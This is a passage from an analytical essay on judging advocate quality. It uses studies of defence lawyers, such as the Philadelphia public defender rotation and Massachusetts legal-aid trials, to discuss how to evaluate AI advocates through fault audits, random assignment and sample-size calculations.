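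Hicks's lawyer, in Wisconsin, also decided against DNA testing and never discussed the decision with his client. He later said that not testing was a strategy, that he had expected the judge to exclude the hair evidence, and that testing was expensive. But he admitted he had never looked up the price. In 1995, an appeals court rejected these explanations and reversed the conviction.

West presents the two rulings as a sign of how differently courts apply the same test, which would be a problem of reliability. But by the time the Wisconsin court ruled, a test had excluded Hicks as the source of one of the hairs, while Sutton had no test result to show. The two courts may therefore have applied roughly the same rule. If so, the problem is one of validity, because the courts recognised the failure to test as a serious mistake only after somebody had done the test. Garrett identifies four exonerees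 who complained that their lawyers had not requested a DNA test that was available at the time and would have cleared them, and of these only Hicks won.

Sutton's case also shows that review depends on a second advocate. The Texas court reasonably asked why his new lawyer had not obtained a test before the hearing, but this meant that a gap in the new lawyer's work protected the first lawyer from being found inadequate.

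### Reasons the lawyers never gave

To study how judges reach these rulings, Scherr searched a legal database for opinions that mentioned both DNA and ineffective counsel. He examined 500 of more than 3,000 results and found 317 that dealt with a complaint about a lawyer in a DNA case. The opinions came from 44 states and covered about thirty years. Courts dismissed 18 of the complaints on procedural grounds. Of the other 299, they denied 93%, granted 4.7% and sent 2.3% back for a hearing.

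Judges applying the performance test are supposed to compare a lawyer's work with professional norms, but Scherr found no court that consulted any outside source to learn what those norms were for DNA cases. Many judges simply thought of a reason the lawyer might have had for acting as he did. In one Michigan case, a lawyer had formally accepted the prosecution's DNA results, and the court said he "could have reasonably decided" to avoid drawing the jury's attention to them. That reason excuses him only if he had looked into the results and found them sound, and the court did not check whether he had. Scherr examined in detail 26 cases in which the prisoner complained of poor investigation, and in at least 15 the court skipped the closer scrutiny that *Strickland* requires when a lawyer has investigated little.

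West saw that courts in the exonerees' cases also tended to assume a lawyer had a good reason for leaving something out when the record did not show why.

Judges may also overestimate how hard it is to challenge DNA evidence. Scherr describes an experiment in which American government scientists sent 108 laboratories the same mixture of several people's DNA, along with samples from three suspects. Seventy-four laboratories wrongly reported that the third suspect's DNA was in the mixture. Scherr also collected 59 cases in which the defence won an acquittal or dismissal despite the prosecution's DNA evidence. Lawyers volunteered many of these cases, so they don't show how often such challenges succeed, only that a lawyer who accepts DNA evidence without examining it can lose a winnable case.

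### One win in about 600 federal cases

Prisoners rarely win under the doubly deferential review in federal court. King, Cheesman and Ostrom (2007), in *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts*, took a random sample of 2,384 cases, excluding death sentences, that state prisoners filed in 2003 and 2004. Court files showed the prisoner's claims in 1,521 of them, and 768 of these, about half, included a complaint about a lawyer. Prisoners had won only seven of the sampled cases, on any ground, when the study ended.

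Published accounts differ on how many of the prisoners won because of a bad lawyer. *Rethinking the Federal Role in State Criminal Justice* (Hoffmann and King, 2009), which Garrett quotes, reports one such win, which a higher court later reversed. That prisoner, Thomas Brewster, had an appeal lawyer who failed to argue that the police search was illegal. But *Enforcing Effective Assistance After Martinez* (King, 2013) reports that two prisoners in the sample eventually won because their trial lawyers were inadequate. Brewster cannot be one of the two, since he complained about his appeal lawyer and lost in the end. The accounts probably differ because almost 200 cases were still pending when the first count ended, while King's figure comes from a follow-up after the appeals. By then, the number of prisoners who had won in the district courts had risen from seven to twelve.

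If about half of all 2,384 cases included a complaint about a lawyer, two wins would be a success rate of about one in 600. King estimates a higher rate for Michigan, where about 1.3% of federal petitions complaining about trial lawyers succeeded between 2005 and 2010. That estimate depends on assumptions about how many petitions courts dismissed before the state had to respond.

Most of the losing prisoners never got a real examination of their lawyer's work. In the national sample, 92% of prisoners represented themselves, and courts dismissed 22% of the completed cases for missing the one-year deadline. King reports that fewer than 1% received a hearing where they could present evidence. Eight of the twelve prisoners who won in the district courts had lawyers, perhaps partly because lawyers prefer promising cases.

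Prisoners under sentence of death did much better. King and colleagues also studied 368 of their cases, and the prisoner had a lawyer in all but 26. Courts granted some relief in 33 of the 267 completed cases (12%), compared with about 0.35% of the other prisoners' completed cases. The same legal tests applied to complaints about lawyers in both groups. Death penalty cases differ in other ways, and most of these prisoners who won relief had only their sentence changed, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the quality of their defence. But review probably detects more inadequate defence when someone has the time and skill to look for it.

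### Why these figures are not a miss rate

Courts rejected 44 of the 54 exonerees' complaints about their lawyers (81%), but some of those 44 lawyers may have defended their clients adequately. Eyewitnesses helped to convict 79% of the first 200 exonerees, and a good lawyer can fail to cast doubt on a sincere witness who has identified the wrong person. The 81% rejection rate therefore can't be taken as the share of inadequate lawyers that review misses.

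The sample of exonerees also overrepresents cases that review failed to correct. A prisoner who won a new trial because of his lawyer's mistakes and was then acquitted did not need a DNA test, so he does not appear among the 255. If review rescued half of all innocent people with inadequate lawyers, a study of those who still needed a DNA test would contain mainly the other half, and review would look almost useless. The few exonerees who did win on review are mostly people whose cases continued afterwards. For example, two clients of the lawyer who lost his licence won new trials, but juries convicted them again. This bias is serious, and neither West's study nor Garrett's can remove it.

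The low success rates in federal court may also reflect weak complaints, since prisoners have little to lose by complaining and many complaints are vague or plainly wrong. If only one complaint in 600 were justified, a perfect court would grant one in 600. Even the comparison between exonerees and other prisoners is uncertain, because West and Garrett take different success rates for complaints about lawyers from the same 1994 study of prisoners' petitions. West takes 8% and Garrett takes 1%. The exonerees did only a little better than other prisoners on West's figure, but about ten times better on Garrett's.

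Written opinions are a selected sample too. West used only published decisions, and Scherr says his sample was not random and depended on how the database ranked its results. A trial judge who quickly orders a new trial may leave no opinion for researchers to find.

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and condemn adequate work. A lawyer has a reason to call a deliberate choice an oversight if he wants to help a former client, because an oversight is easier to attack, and to call an oversight strategy if he is worried about his reputation, so what he says years later is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time. The lawyer who represented three of the successful exonerees had testified that he was too stressed during their trial to think straight, but he said this in the case about his own misconduct, where stress was a convenient excuse.

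These objections rule out a precise miss rate, but they don't show that deferential review is reliable. Sutton's lawyer took money for a test and never ordered it, and the court had heard testimony about this. Scherr's finding that judges did not look up professional norms doesn't depend on which prisoners were innocent. None of these studies estimated the miss rate properly, which would require having experienced lawyers grade a representative set of files without knowing how the courts had ruled, then comparing the grades with the rulings.

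### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator reviews one case from each of 1,000 AI advocates, 300 of which are inadequate. Because the review is deferential, it flags only 15% of the inadequate advocates and 1% of the adequate ones, so it misses 255 inadequate advocates.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Adequate | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

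Of the 52 flagged advocates, 45 are inadequate, so a flag raises the probability that an advocate is inadequate from 30% to about 87%. But 255 of the 948 advocates that passed are inadequate too, so a pass lowers the probability only from 30% to about 27%.

The review's findings of inadequacy can therefore be trustworthy even when its approvals are nearly worthless. The review flags 5.2% of the advocates, and a developer could misleadingly report that figure as the failure rate without correcting for the inadequate advocates the reviewer missed.

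Flagging fewer adequate advocates by mistake would not help clients. Even if the review never made this mistake, an advocate who passed would still have a 27% probability of being inadequate. To reduce that probability to 5%, the review would have to catch about 88% of inadequate advocates instead of 15%.

Reviewing more cases helps only if the reviewer has a fresh chance of noticing the problem each time. If the chances were independent, an advocate that passed on ten cases would have about a 9% probability of being inadequate. But if the advocate never looks for exceptions in a policy and the reviewer never checks for them, ten passes are no more evidence that it lacks this fault than one pass.

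### AI evaluations that look only for gross errors

An evaluation of an AI advocate can be deferential even if nobody intended it to be. Suppose an automated check fails an appeal letter if it misses the deadline, cites a study that doesn't exist or insults the insurer. These are good reasons to fail a letter, but Ben's advocate could avoid all three faults and still overlook the one exception in his policy that might have covered him. The letter would pass, because nothing in it looks wrong to a reviewer who hasn't read the policy.

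Sutton faced the same problem. Often a reviewer can tell that an advocate skipped an important step only by taking that step, which can be impossible for a prisoner without money or a lawyer. Someone evaluating an AI advocate may need only a few dollars to have another model search the policy for exceptions and an experienced person check what it finds. The evaluator should do this for at least a random sample of the letters that pass the first check, because rechecking only the flagged letters will never reveal what that check misses.

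The evaluator can also measure the check's detection rate directly. She can take 20 good case files, remove one important step from each, and mix them with files she has left alone. In one file she might delete the search for exceptions, and in another the request for a specialist's letter, changing the final appeal to match. If reviewers who don't know which files she altered flag only three of the 20, they are catching about 15% of such faults. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true detection rate could be lower.

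If a log is missing or cuts off halfway, the evaluator doesn't know what the advocate did. If the evaluator gave the advocate the benefit of the doubt, as courts tend to do for lawyers, a developer could improve its results by recording less. The evaluator should instead mark such cases "not assessed" and report how many there were. If a developer reports that 95 of 100 cases passed, but 40 of those 95 had no usable log, reviewers have approved 55 of the 60 cases they could examine. If the developer controls the logging and the gaps continue, the evaluator should refuse to certify the advocate until the developer fixes them.

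## Comparing advocates when cases are assigned by chance

A fault that reviewers overlook may still show up in an advocate's results. But comparing two advocates' results reveals it only if their cases were equally strong, and the surest way to arrange that is to assign the cases at random.

### How chance removes sorting

Suppose half of all patients have cases like Ana's and half have cases like Ben's. As before, good work wins 98% of cases like Ana's and 20% of cases like Ben's, while sloppy work wins 90% and 5%. If the careful advocate has a reputation for difficult appeals, four in five of its clients may have cases like Ben's, and it will win about 36% of its cases. The sloppy advocate, if four in five of its clients have cases like Ana's, will win 73%. If patients are assigned to advocates by coin flip, the careful one wins 59% and the sloppy one about 48%.

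Random assignment does not depend on anything about a case, including things nobody recorded, such as whether a witness is believable. One advocate may still get easier cases by luck, but luck matters less as cases accumulate, and statisticians can estimate how much of a gap in results it might explain. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compares this to baseball, where one batter may face much better pitchers than another over a few games, but both face much the same pitching over a whole season.

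Few organisations assign cases at random. Abrams and Yoon contacted more than fifty American public defender offices, and the overwhelming majority did not. In many offices, a senior lawyer chooses who takes each case. If she gives the hardest cases to her best lawyer, that lawyer may end up with the worst record in the office.

### Every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia

Until April 1993, Philadelphia's public defender organisation represented nearly all poor defendants except those charged with murder, who got appointed private counsel. It then began representing some of these murder defendants too. A magistrate decided at a hearing of two or three minutes, usually by video, whether the defendant could afford a lawyer. A clerk logged those who could not and assigned every fifth one to the public defender. The assignment was by rotation rather than lottery, but a defendant's place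 in the log had nothing to do with the strength of the case.

Anderson and Heaton studied people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005. They excluded defendants who could pay and cases with missing or unresolved records, which left 3,157 defendants. The clerk had assigned 480 of them to the public defender and 2,677 to appointed private counsel. The public defender's share was 15% instead of 20% because the clerk sometimes skipped the public defender's turn, for example when the office already represented another defendant in the same case. Skipping could have left private lawyers with more of the crimes that involved several people, but cases in both groups averaged about 1.7 defendants.

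If the rotation worked, the two groups should have been similar before the lawyers started work. Anderson and Heaton compared 29 characteristics, including age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, and most were close. The largest difference was in earlier theft charges, which 44.0% of the public defender's group had faced, compared with 38.5% of the other group. Chance alone should make one or two of 29 differences look significant, and a test of all the differences together gave no good reason to doubt the rotation (p = 0.17).

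The groups differed more in their current charges. Prosecutors had brought a weapons charge against 83.3% of the defendants assigned private lawyers and 77.3% of those assigned the public defender. But prosecutors could still change the charges after the clerk assigned a lawyer, so the lawyers' work may have caused this difference.

### From assignment to representation

Judges gave life sentences to 26.2% of the defendants first assigned appointed private counsel and 19.5% of those first assigned the public defender. This gap of 6.7 percentage points understates the difference a public defender made, because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59.2% of those first assigned the public defender still had one at the formal arraignment, a later hearing on the charges. The others had hired a private lawyer, or the public defender had found a conflict of interest. Of those first assigned private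 counsel, 15.5% had moved to the public defender, many as replacements for clients it had lost.

Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group. The public defender represents 592 in one group and 155 in the other, a difference of 437. The group with more public defenders receives 195 life sentences and the other receives 262, a difference of 67. If the clerk's assignment affected sentences only by changing who represented people, those 437 extra clients must account for all 67 of the avoided life sentences:

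(0.195 − 0.262) / (0.592 − 0.155) = −0.067 / 0.437 ≈ −0.15

Representation by a public defender therefore reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the clerk's assignment as the instrument. It covers only defendants whose type of lawyer depended on that assignment, not those who would have had the same type either way.

The calculation goes wrong if being assigned a public defender helped people in some way other than through representation. Suppose a public defender found a useful witness and then had to hand over the case because of a conflict. The client benefits but is counted as not represented by the public defender, so dividing by 0.437 overstates the effect of representation. Anderson and Heaton tried to limit this problem by recording who represented each defendant at an early stage.

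The preferred estimates also adjust for the defendant's age, race, sex, criminal record and charges. The table shows them alongside the unadjusted estimates and estimates from an ordinary regression, which compares defendants by the lawyer they actually had.

| | Assigned private counsel | Assigned public defender | Effect, unadjusted | Effect, adjusted | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
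| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −2.0 points | −3.7 points | −3.0 points |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −5.1 points | −11.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −15.3 points | −16.1 points | −4.6 points |
| Expected time served | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years | −2.6 years | −0.7 years |

In the adjusted estimates, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time served by 24%, relative to the averages for defendants assigned private counsel. Anderson and Heaton calculated expected time served from the records of earlier prisoners of similar age with similar sentences.

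The results for life sentences and time served are solid, since adjustment hardly changes them. The murder conviction result is weaker. Without adjustment it is not statistically significant, and with adjustment the plausible range is from practically no effect to a reduction of 22 points. It is also not significant after Anderson and Heaton's correction for testing many outcomes at once.

About four in five defendants were convicted of something, whichever lawyer they had. Public defenders seem to have helped mainly by getting their clients better plea bargains. Of the defendants assigned to them, 38.4% pleaded guilty, compared with 28.1% of the others. Anderson and Heaton suggest that more of these clients pleaded guilty to lesser charges and so avoided the risk of a life sentence.

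A 62% reduction implies that roughly six in ten of the life sentences given to private lawyers' clients would not have happened with a public defender. That is far above any reading of the "reasonable probability" that *Strickland* requires. But an individual prisoner cannot win with this figure, because he must identify particular errors by his own lawyer.

### What an ordinary comparison would have shown

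Most earlier studies of defence lawyers used ordinary regression. When applied to the Philadelphia data, this method shows no significant effect on murder convictions, and its estimate of the effect on life sentences is less than a third of the estimate based on chance assignment. Regression adjusts for recorded differences between clients, but the defendants who kept a public defender may also have differed in ways that courts don't record. Anderson and Heaton did find recorded differences between the groups. For example, defendants facing weapons charges were less likely to end up with a public defender.

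Sorting hid most of the public defenders' advantage in Philadelphia but exaggerated it in San Francisco. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, found that San Francisco defendants with a public defender received prison terms about 33% shorter than those with appointed private counsel. After he adjusted for the defendants and their charges, the gap fell to less than 19%. An analyst who knows only that sorting exists therefore can't tell whether the true difference is larger or smaller than the observed one.

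The same problem affects any leaderboard that ranks AI advocates by their success with their own customers. Even if a website adjusts each agent's success rate for the insurer, the treatment and the amount at stake, one agent may attract patients whose doctors write excellent letters, which the website doesn't record. The comparison is also skewed if people try a cheap agent first and pay for another only after it fails, because the second agent then gets mostly difficult cases. Such rankings might still identify an agent that loses nearly every case, but they can't reliably order agents whose success rates are ten percentage points apart.

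### Limits of the Philadelphia study

The study cannot show whether public defenders prevented death sentences. Only 1.3% of defendants in each group received one, and the estimate is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. The equal rates surprised most of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed, because no client the public defender represented at trial had ever been sentenced to death.

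Before 2003, the courts' computer system did not keep a full history of who represented each defendant. The study therefore treats the lawyer at the formal arraignment as the lawyer for the whole case. The head of the public defender's murder unit said that later changes were rare.

Philadelphia may also be an extreme case. It paid appointed lawyers unusually low flat fees, while the public defender gave each client two salaried lawyers and, where needed, an investigator. The study measures the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much of it came from the second lawyer or how well the private lawyers would have done with better pay.

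One of the two researchers, Anderson, worked from 1996 to 2004 for the same public defender organisation, in a unit that handled death penalty cases. He disclosed this, and he could not have influenced which defendants the clerk assigned to the organisation. But researchers choose how to adjust their estimates, and the murder conviction result depends on that choice. The life sentence result deserves more weight because it holds whichever adjustment they choose.

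Even a perfect version of the study would show only which group of lawyers did better, not whether either group was adequate. Still, a 15-point gap in the rate of life sentences is a strong reason to suspect that many of the private lawyers' files would fail a review.

### Lawyers in other courts

Public defenders also did better in the federal courts. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, estimated that expected sentences were nearly eight months longer with appointed private counsel. Federal districts are supposed to assign cases at random. Iyengar checked this by testing, for each district and year, whether a defendant's characteristics and alleged crime predicted the type of lawyer. If assignment were always random, about 5% of the tests would fail by chance. More than a third failed, and she dropped those districts and years, which left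 about 50,000 cases from 51 districts. An evaluator should make the same check before trusting a claim that cases were assigned at random.

Shem-Tov compared people charged in the same case because he had no lottery or rotation to use. San Francisco's public defender normally represents only one of them, and the court appoints private lawyers for the others. A lawyer from the office has about an hour to choose the client. The head of the office said it tried to take the person in the most trouble, while representatives of the bar association suspected it of choosing easier cases. Shem-Tov found no sign that it did either in the records of 7,164 defendants. The public defender's clients were 6.4% less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were about 10% shorter. The true benefit may be larger, because a public defender who gets evidence thrown out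 can also help the other defendants in the case.

Individual lawyers differ too. In Las Vegas, the public defender's office scheduled its lawyers for hearing dates before anyone knew which cases would come up. Abrams and Yoon used this to compare 76 lawyers who handled 11,866 felony cases. Of all clients, 39% were jailed or imprisoned, and the rate was 14 percentage points lower for a lawyer near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile) than for one near the bottom (the 10th). The real gap is probably smaller, because each lawyer had only about 156 cases, few enough that 76 identical lawyers would show a gap of about ten points by luck. A statistical test ruled out luck as the whole explanation.

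In Las Vegas, lawyers with ten more years in the office obtained sentences 17% shorter, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference. But Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 private lawyers whom a Texas county assigned to minor criminal cases by rotation, and found that the better ones had less experience and had attended lower-ranked law schools. In San Francisco, public defenders were more successful than private counsel, even though their median experience was six years, compared with 22 for private counsel. Credentials are therefore a poor substitute for measuring results, and the same is probably true of an AI agent's credentials, such as the size of its model or its score on a law exam.

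Mikdash and colleagues also found that a better lawyer raised the chance of a dismissal by about twice as much for Black defendants as for white ones. An average can hide differences like this, so an evaluator should decide in advance which groups of clients to examine separately.

### Setting up a live comparison of AI advocates

A service handling insurance appeals might want to know whether a new agent does better than its current one. It would first check that a case is suitable for either agent and that the client agrees to take part. A computer would then pick the agent at random and record the choice. The assignment comes last because staff who knew it in advance could hold back a difficult case until the other agent's turn.

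A predictable rotation is vulnerable to this kind of steering. Bankruptcy courts are supposed to assign cases at random to trustees, the private lawyers who audit a debtor's finances. *Manipulating Random Assignment* found that in Chicago and parts of New York, lawyers filing cases timed them strategically, and trustees in the same court received noticeably different cases.

The service should assign each whole case to one agent, because a bad first letter can weaken everything that follows. If several patients are contesting the same clause with the same insurer, they should all get the same agent. Otherwise, a good argument for one patient may help the others and hide the difference between the agents. Randomizing separately for each insurer and type of refusal ensures that both agents face a similar mix of opponents.

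Both agents should run with the version and computing budget that ordinary clients get, because the same advocate can do better or worse work under different arrangements. Agan, Freedman and Owens, in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, compared Texas lawyers' results in cases that courts assigned to them with their results in cases where clients hired them. Part of the gap between assigned and hired lawyers arose because the same lawyers got different results in the two roles. A trial of an agent with a generous budget is weak evidence of how well the cheaper version that most clients will use performs.

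To find out whether the new agent is adequate, the service also needs to assign a third group of cases to human practitioners whose work already meets the minimum standard. It can decide in advance how much worse than these practitioners an agent can do and still pass.

Some companies won't randomise but do use a fixed cutoff, such as sending every claim below £500 to an AI agent. An evaluator can then compare claims just under the cutoff with claims just over it, which should be nearly alike. Choi, Huang and colleagues did this in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), which studied a Chinese consumer lender that left its smallest overdue debts to AI callers permanently and moved larger ones to human callers within days. After a year, the AI callers had recovered about five percentage points less of the overdue money. They followed scripts and sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories,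 so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

### Cases that switch to a human

Many AI services pass difficult cases to a person, which can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose 70 of every 100 cases are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and 30 are hard, with a 20% chance. A human who handles all of them wins 62%. An agent that is as good on easy cases and hands over all the hard ones wins 80% of the cases it finishes. If the evaluator counts every case under the advocate that first received it, both groups of cases have a 62% success rate.

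The main result should count each case under the advocate first assigned to it. This shows how clients fare when a service gives them this agent with human backup. Mikdash and colleagues counted the Texas lawyers' cases this way, although 9% of them later went to someone else. Cases that clients abandoned should also stay in the count.

The evaluator can then use the Philadelphia calculation to estimate the agent's effect on the cases it kept. If the agent kept 70% of its cases and handled none of the others, she divides the gap in results by 0.7. But this assumes the agent had no effect on the cases it gave up, which is often doubtful.

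Choi and colleagues tested what happens when human callers take over cases from an AI. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and then to humans, and others to humans throughout. By the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then hardly changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers first called by an AI were also slightly more likely to pay late in later months. An evaluator who treated the handed-over cases as purely human work would have blamed the humans for part of this loss.

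A good agent can make its human colleagues look worse in another way, by leaving them the harder cases. When the lender improved its AI callers, they collected about three points more in the first few days, and the humans who took over on the sixth day collected about three points less. The AI had already persuaded the easier borrowers, so the humans collected less even though they had not become worse at their jobs.

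### Giving someone a possibly weaker advocate

Random assignment gives some clients the worse advocate. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows which advocate is better, because no client gives up a known advantage. It is also easier to defend when there aren't enough good advocates for everyone. If a charity has human caseworkers for only 200 of its 1,000 applicants, a lottery is at least as fair as serving whoever applies first, and it produces evidence that may help later applicants.

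Neither argument justifies using an agent before it has passed the checklist of routine steps on old or invented cases. The service should also start with disputes where mistakes are easy to fix. A client can ask for a discount again next month, but a missed appeal deadline may be final.

Clients should be told that their advocate will be chosen by chance and what the alternatives are, and they should be able to refuse without losing the help they would otherwise have had. A person should be able to take over any case that is going badly. This makes the two groups' results more alike, but protecting the client matters more than a clean comparison. The service should write down in advance how large a gap between the groups' results would make it stop the trial early. Setting that limit is partly a moral decision. If benefits or housing are at stake, it may be right to stop on evidence that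 falls short of the usual statistical standard.

### Opponents who adapt

An insurer may learn to recognise the new agent's letters. If it starts sending them to a stricter reviewer, the agent's success rate will fall even though its work hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore report results month by month and keep assigning a small share of cases at random after the main trial ends. Using the same layout and sender's name for both agents makes it harder for the insurer to treat them differently, though it may still recognise each agent's style.

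Adaptation can also distort the comparison between the agents. Suppose the new agent sends such long appeals that the insurer's reviewers have less time for everyone else's. If they then refuse the current agent's appeals more hastily, the comparison will overstate the new agent's advantage. If every client switched to the new agent, the reviewers would be overwhelmed, and its success rate might fall or rise depending on whether they responded by refusing appeals or granting them.

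To measure this, the service can assign whole insurers instead of individual patients, so that each insurer receives appeals from only the new agent or only the current one. It could also switch each insurer between the agents every few months, in a random order. These designs capture more of the insurers' response, but they need many insurers or many periods. With switching, an insurer that has learned to resist one agent also keeps that knowledge when the other takes over.

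## Choosing the outcome to count and the number of cases needed

Random assignment gives two advocates comparable cases, but the evaluator still has to choose which result to count, and that choice can decide the finding. In Philadelphia, the two assigned groups' rates of life sentences differed by 6.7 percentage points, but their rates of conviction on any charge differed by only 0.9 points. Anderson and Heaton also found no difference in the number of charges on which courts convicted defendants. An evaluator who counted only convictions would have concluded that the type of lawyer hardly mattered.

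### The number of cases a comparison needs

A common approximation gives the number of cases needed to detect a gap in a yes-or-no outcome:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *n* is the number of cases in each group, *p* is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and *d* is the gap the evaluator wants to detect, written as a proportion (0.067 for 6.7 percentage points). The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the outcome varies from case to case. It is largest when half of the clients win and close to zero when nearly all win or nearly all lose.

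The 16 comes from two conventions. A 5% significance level means that if the advocates were equally good, luck would produce a "significant" gap 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that the comparison would detect a true gap of size *d* 80% of the time. The standard error, or typical error in the measured gap, is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To meet both conventions, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power). Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives roughly 16.

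For life sentences in Philadelphia, the average rate is 0.2285 and the gap is 0.067:

16 × 0.2285 × 0.7715 / 0.067² ≈ 630 cases per group

For guilt on any charge, the average rate is 0.7965 and the gap is 0.009:

16 × 0.7965 × 0.2035 / 0.009² ≈ 32,000 cases per group

The second number is so much larger because the gap is squared. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

Philadelphia's groups of 480 and 2,677 defendants were about as informative as two groups of 814, which was enough to detect the gap in life sentences. For guilt on any charge, a study of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about six percentage points or more. Public defenders may therefore have prevented a modest number of convictions even though the conviction rates were nearly equal. At about 260 defendants a year, the city would have needed more than two centuries to fill two groups of 32,000.

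The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If 20 patients are contesting the same clause with the same insurer and all get the same agent, their results will tend to be similar. The evaluator should then multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients in each such batch and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar results are within a batch, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With batches of 20 and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many cases.

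Showing that an agent is adequate can take more cases than showing that it differs from another. Suppose competent human caseworkers win 60% of appeals, and a service will accept an agent whose win rate is at most five percentage points lower. With that margin as *d*, the trial needs about 1,500 cases per group. If the agent is as good as the caseworkers, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than five points. A trial with 50 cases per group would probably show "no significant difference" even if the agent were ten points worse.

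### Offers of a lawyer in 207 unemployment appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people in Massachusetts who were appealing a decision about unemployment benefits or defending one against a former employer's appeal. All of them had called the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic that law students run under faculty supervision. The researchers randomly chose 78 of the 207 callers to be offered representation. The clinic gave the remaining 129 the names of other organisations that might help.

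After weighting for the changing odds of getting an offer, 76% of the callers with an offer won, compared with 72% of the others. A difference this small could easily be luck. Based on the random assignment alone, the plausible effects of an offer ranged from lowering the win rate by 6 percentage points to raising it by 16. Adjusting for the callers' backgrounds reduced the upper end to 9 points and left the lower end unchanged.

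Greiner and Pattanayak reasonably conclude that the offer probably had no large effect on winning, but the trial doesn't show that it had no effect. By the formula above, a trial of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, and detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,200 cases per group. Greiner and Pattanayak used simulations instead, because they consider power calculations inappropriate once the data are in. When they simulated an offer that raised the win rate by 10 points, about one in five simulated trials still showed a gap as small as the one in the actual trial.

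The same 207 cases were enough to detect a delay. Callers who received an offer waited an average of 53 days for a decision, compared with 37 days for the others. The students needed time to interview witnesses and prepare, so hearings took place later.

Whether the delay hurt a client depended on who had appealed. People whom the state had refused received nothing until they won. They then got back pay, but had gone without income when they most needed it. People whom the state had approved kept receiving payments while their employer appealed. Thirteen of them eventually lost. Greiner and Pattanayak roughly estimate that the delay caused by an offer would bring a typical client in this group of thirteen about $1,500 in extra payments, which the state could try to recover.

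### Offering a lawyer and having one

More than 90% of the callers with an offer had a representative, but about 39% of the other callers found one elsewhere. The trial therefore measured the effect of the clinic's offer. Like the effect of the clerk's assignment in Philadelphia, this understates any benefit of having a lawyer. Some readers of early drafts objected that only actual representation matters and asked the researchers to compare everyone who had a lawyer with everyone who did not.

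Greiner and Pattanayak refused to run that comparison. Someone who keeps calling until they find a lawyer is probably also better at finding documents and persuading witnesses, so they might have won anyway. Greiner and Pattanayak tried to correct for this statistically, but their range for a lawyer's effect on winning went from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they called too wide to be useful.

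The overlap also increases the number of cases a trial needs. Because the two groups' rates of representation differed by only about 51 percentage points, any effect of having a lawyer would look roughly half as large when comparing people who were offered one with people who weren't. Detecting it would take almost four times as many cases. A trial of an AI advocate has the same problem if clients in the comparison group can use a similar agent in another browser tab.

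### Why the offer made little difference

One explanation is that the clinic's callers didn't need much help. Among people appealing a refusal, 65% of those without an offer won, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. They may have had strong cases, or been unusually capable and persistent. Officials may also have done much of a lawyer's work, since a state employee had already gathered the documents and the hearing officer questioned the witnesses. Or the disputes may have been simple enough for most people to handle alone. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the first explanation played a substantial part, but their trial could not separate the three.

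They reject the explanation that the students did poor work, citing the clinic's selective admissions, its supervision and its reputation. They may be right, but they did not have independent practitioners grade the files.

*Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* (Selbin, Charn and colleagues, 2012) describes many legal aid lawyers' hostile reception of the trial. Besides the complaint about offers, critics said that the trial should have tested experienced lawyers instead of students, that research takes resources from clients, and that unfavourable findings would help politicians who wanted to abolish legal aid. The use of students limits how far the finding applies to other lawyers, but it doesn't make the trial a poor test of that clinic.

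Selbin and colleagues were not surprised by the result. They add that years of pressure from Boston's employment lawyers may have made the hearing office fairer to people without a lawyer. If so, the lawyers helped people with and without representation, and comparing the two groups would not measure that shared benefit. An AI advocate could have a similar hidden benefit if its appeals led an insurer to stop refusing a treatment altogether.

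### Two eviction trials with opposite results

*Randomized Evaluation in Access To Justice* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) compares two trials with people facing eviction in Massachusetts. In both, nearly everyone got basic help, such as instruction and assistance with court forms. The researchers then randomly chose who would also get an offer of full representation.

In the district court trial, where the court hears many kinds of case, 35% of the occupants with an offer lost their homes, compared with 62% of the others. The trial had 129 cases, but detecting a gap of 27 points requires only about 55 per group. In the other trial, which mostly involved a specialised housing court, the figures were 67% and 66%. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that occupants with an offer in that trial received about 12.4 hours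 of a lawyer's time. The others received about 1.7 hours, because they could use a lawyer who helped with negotiations on the day of the hearing.

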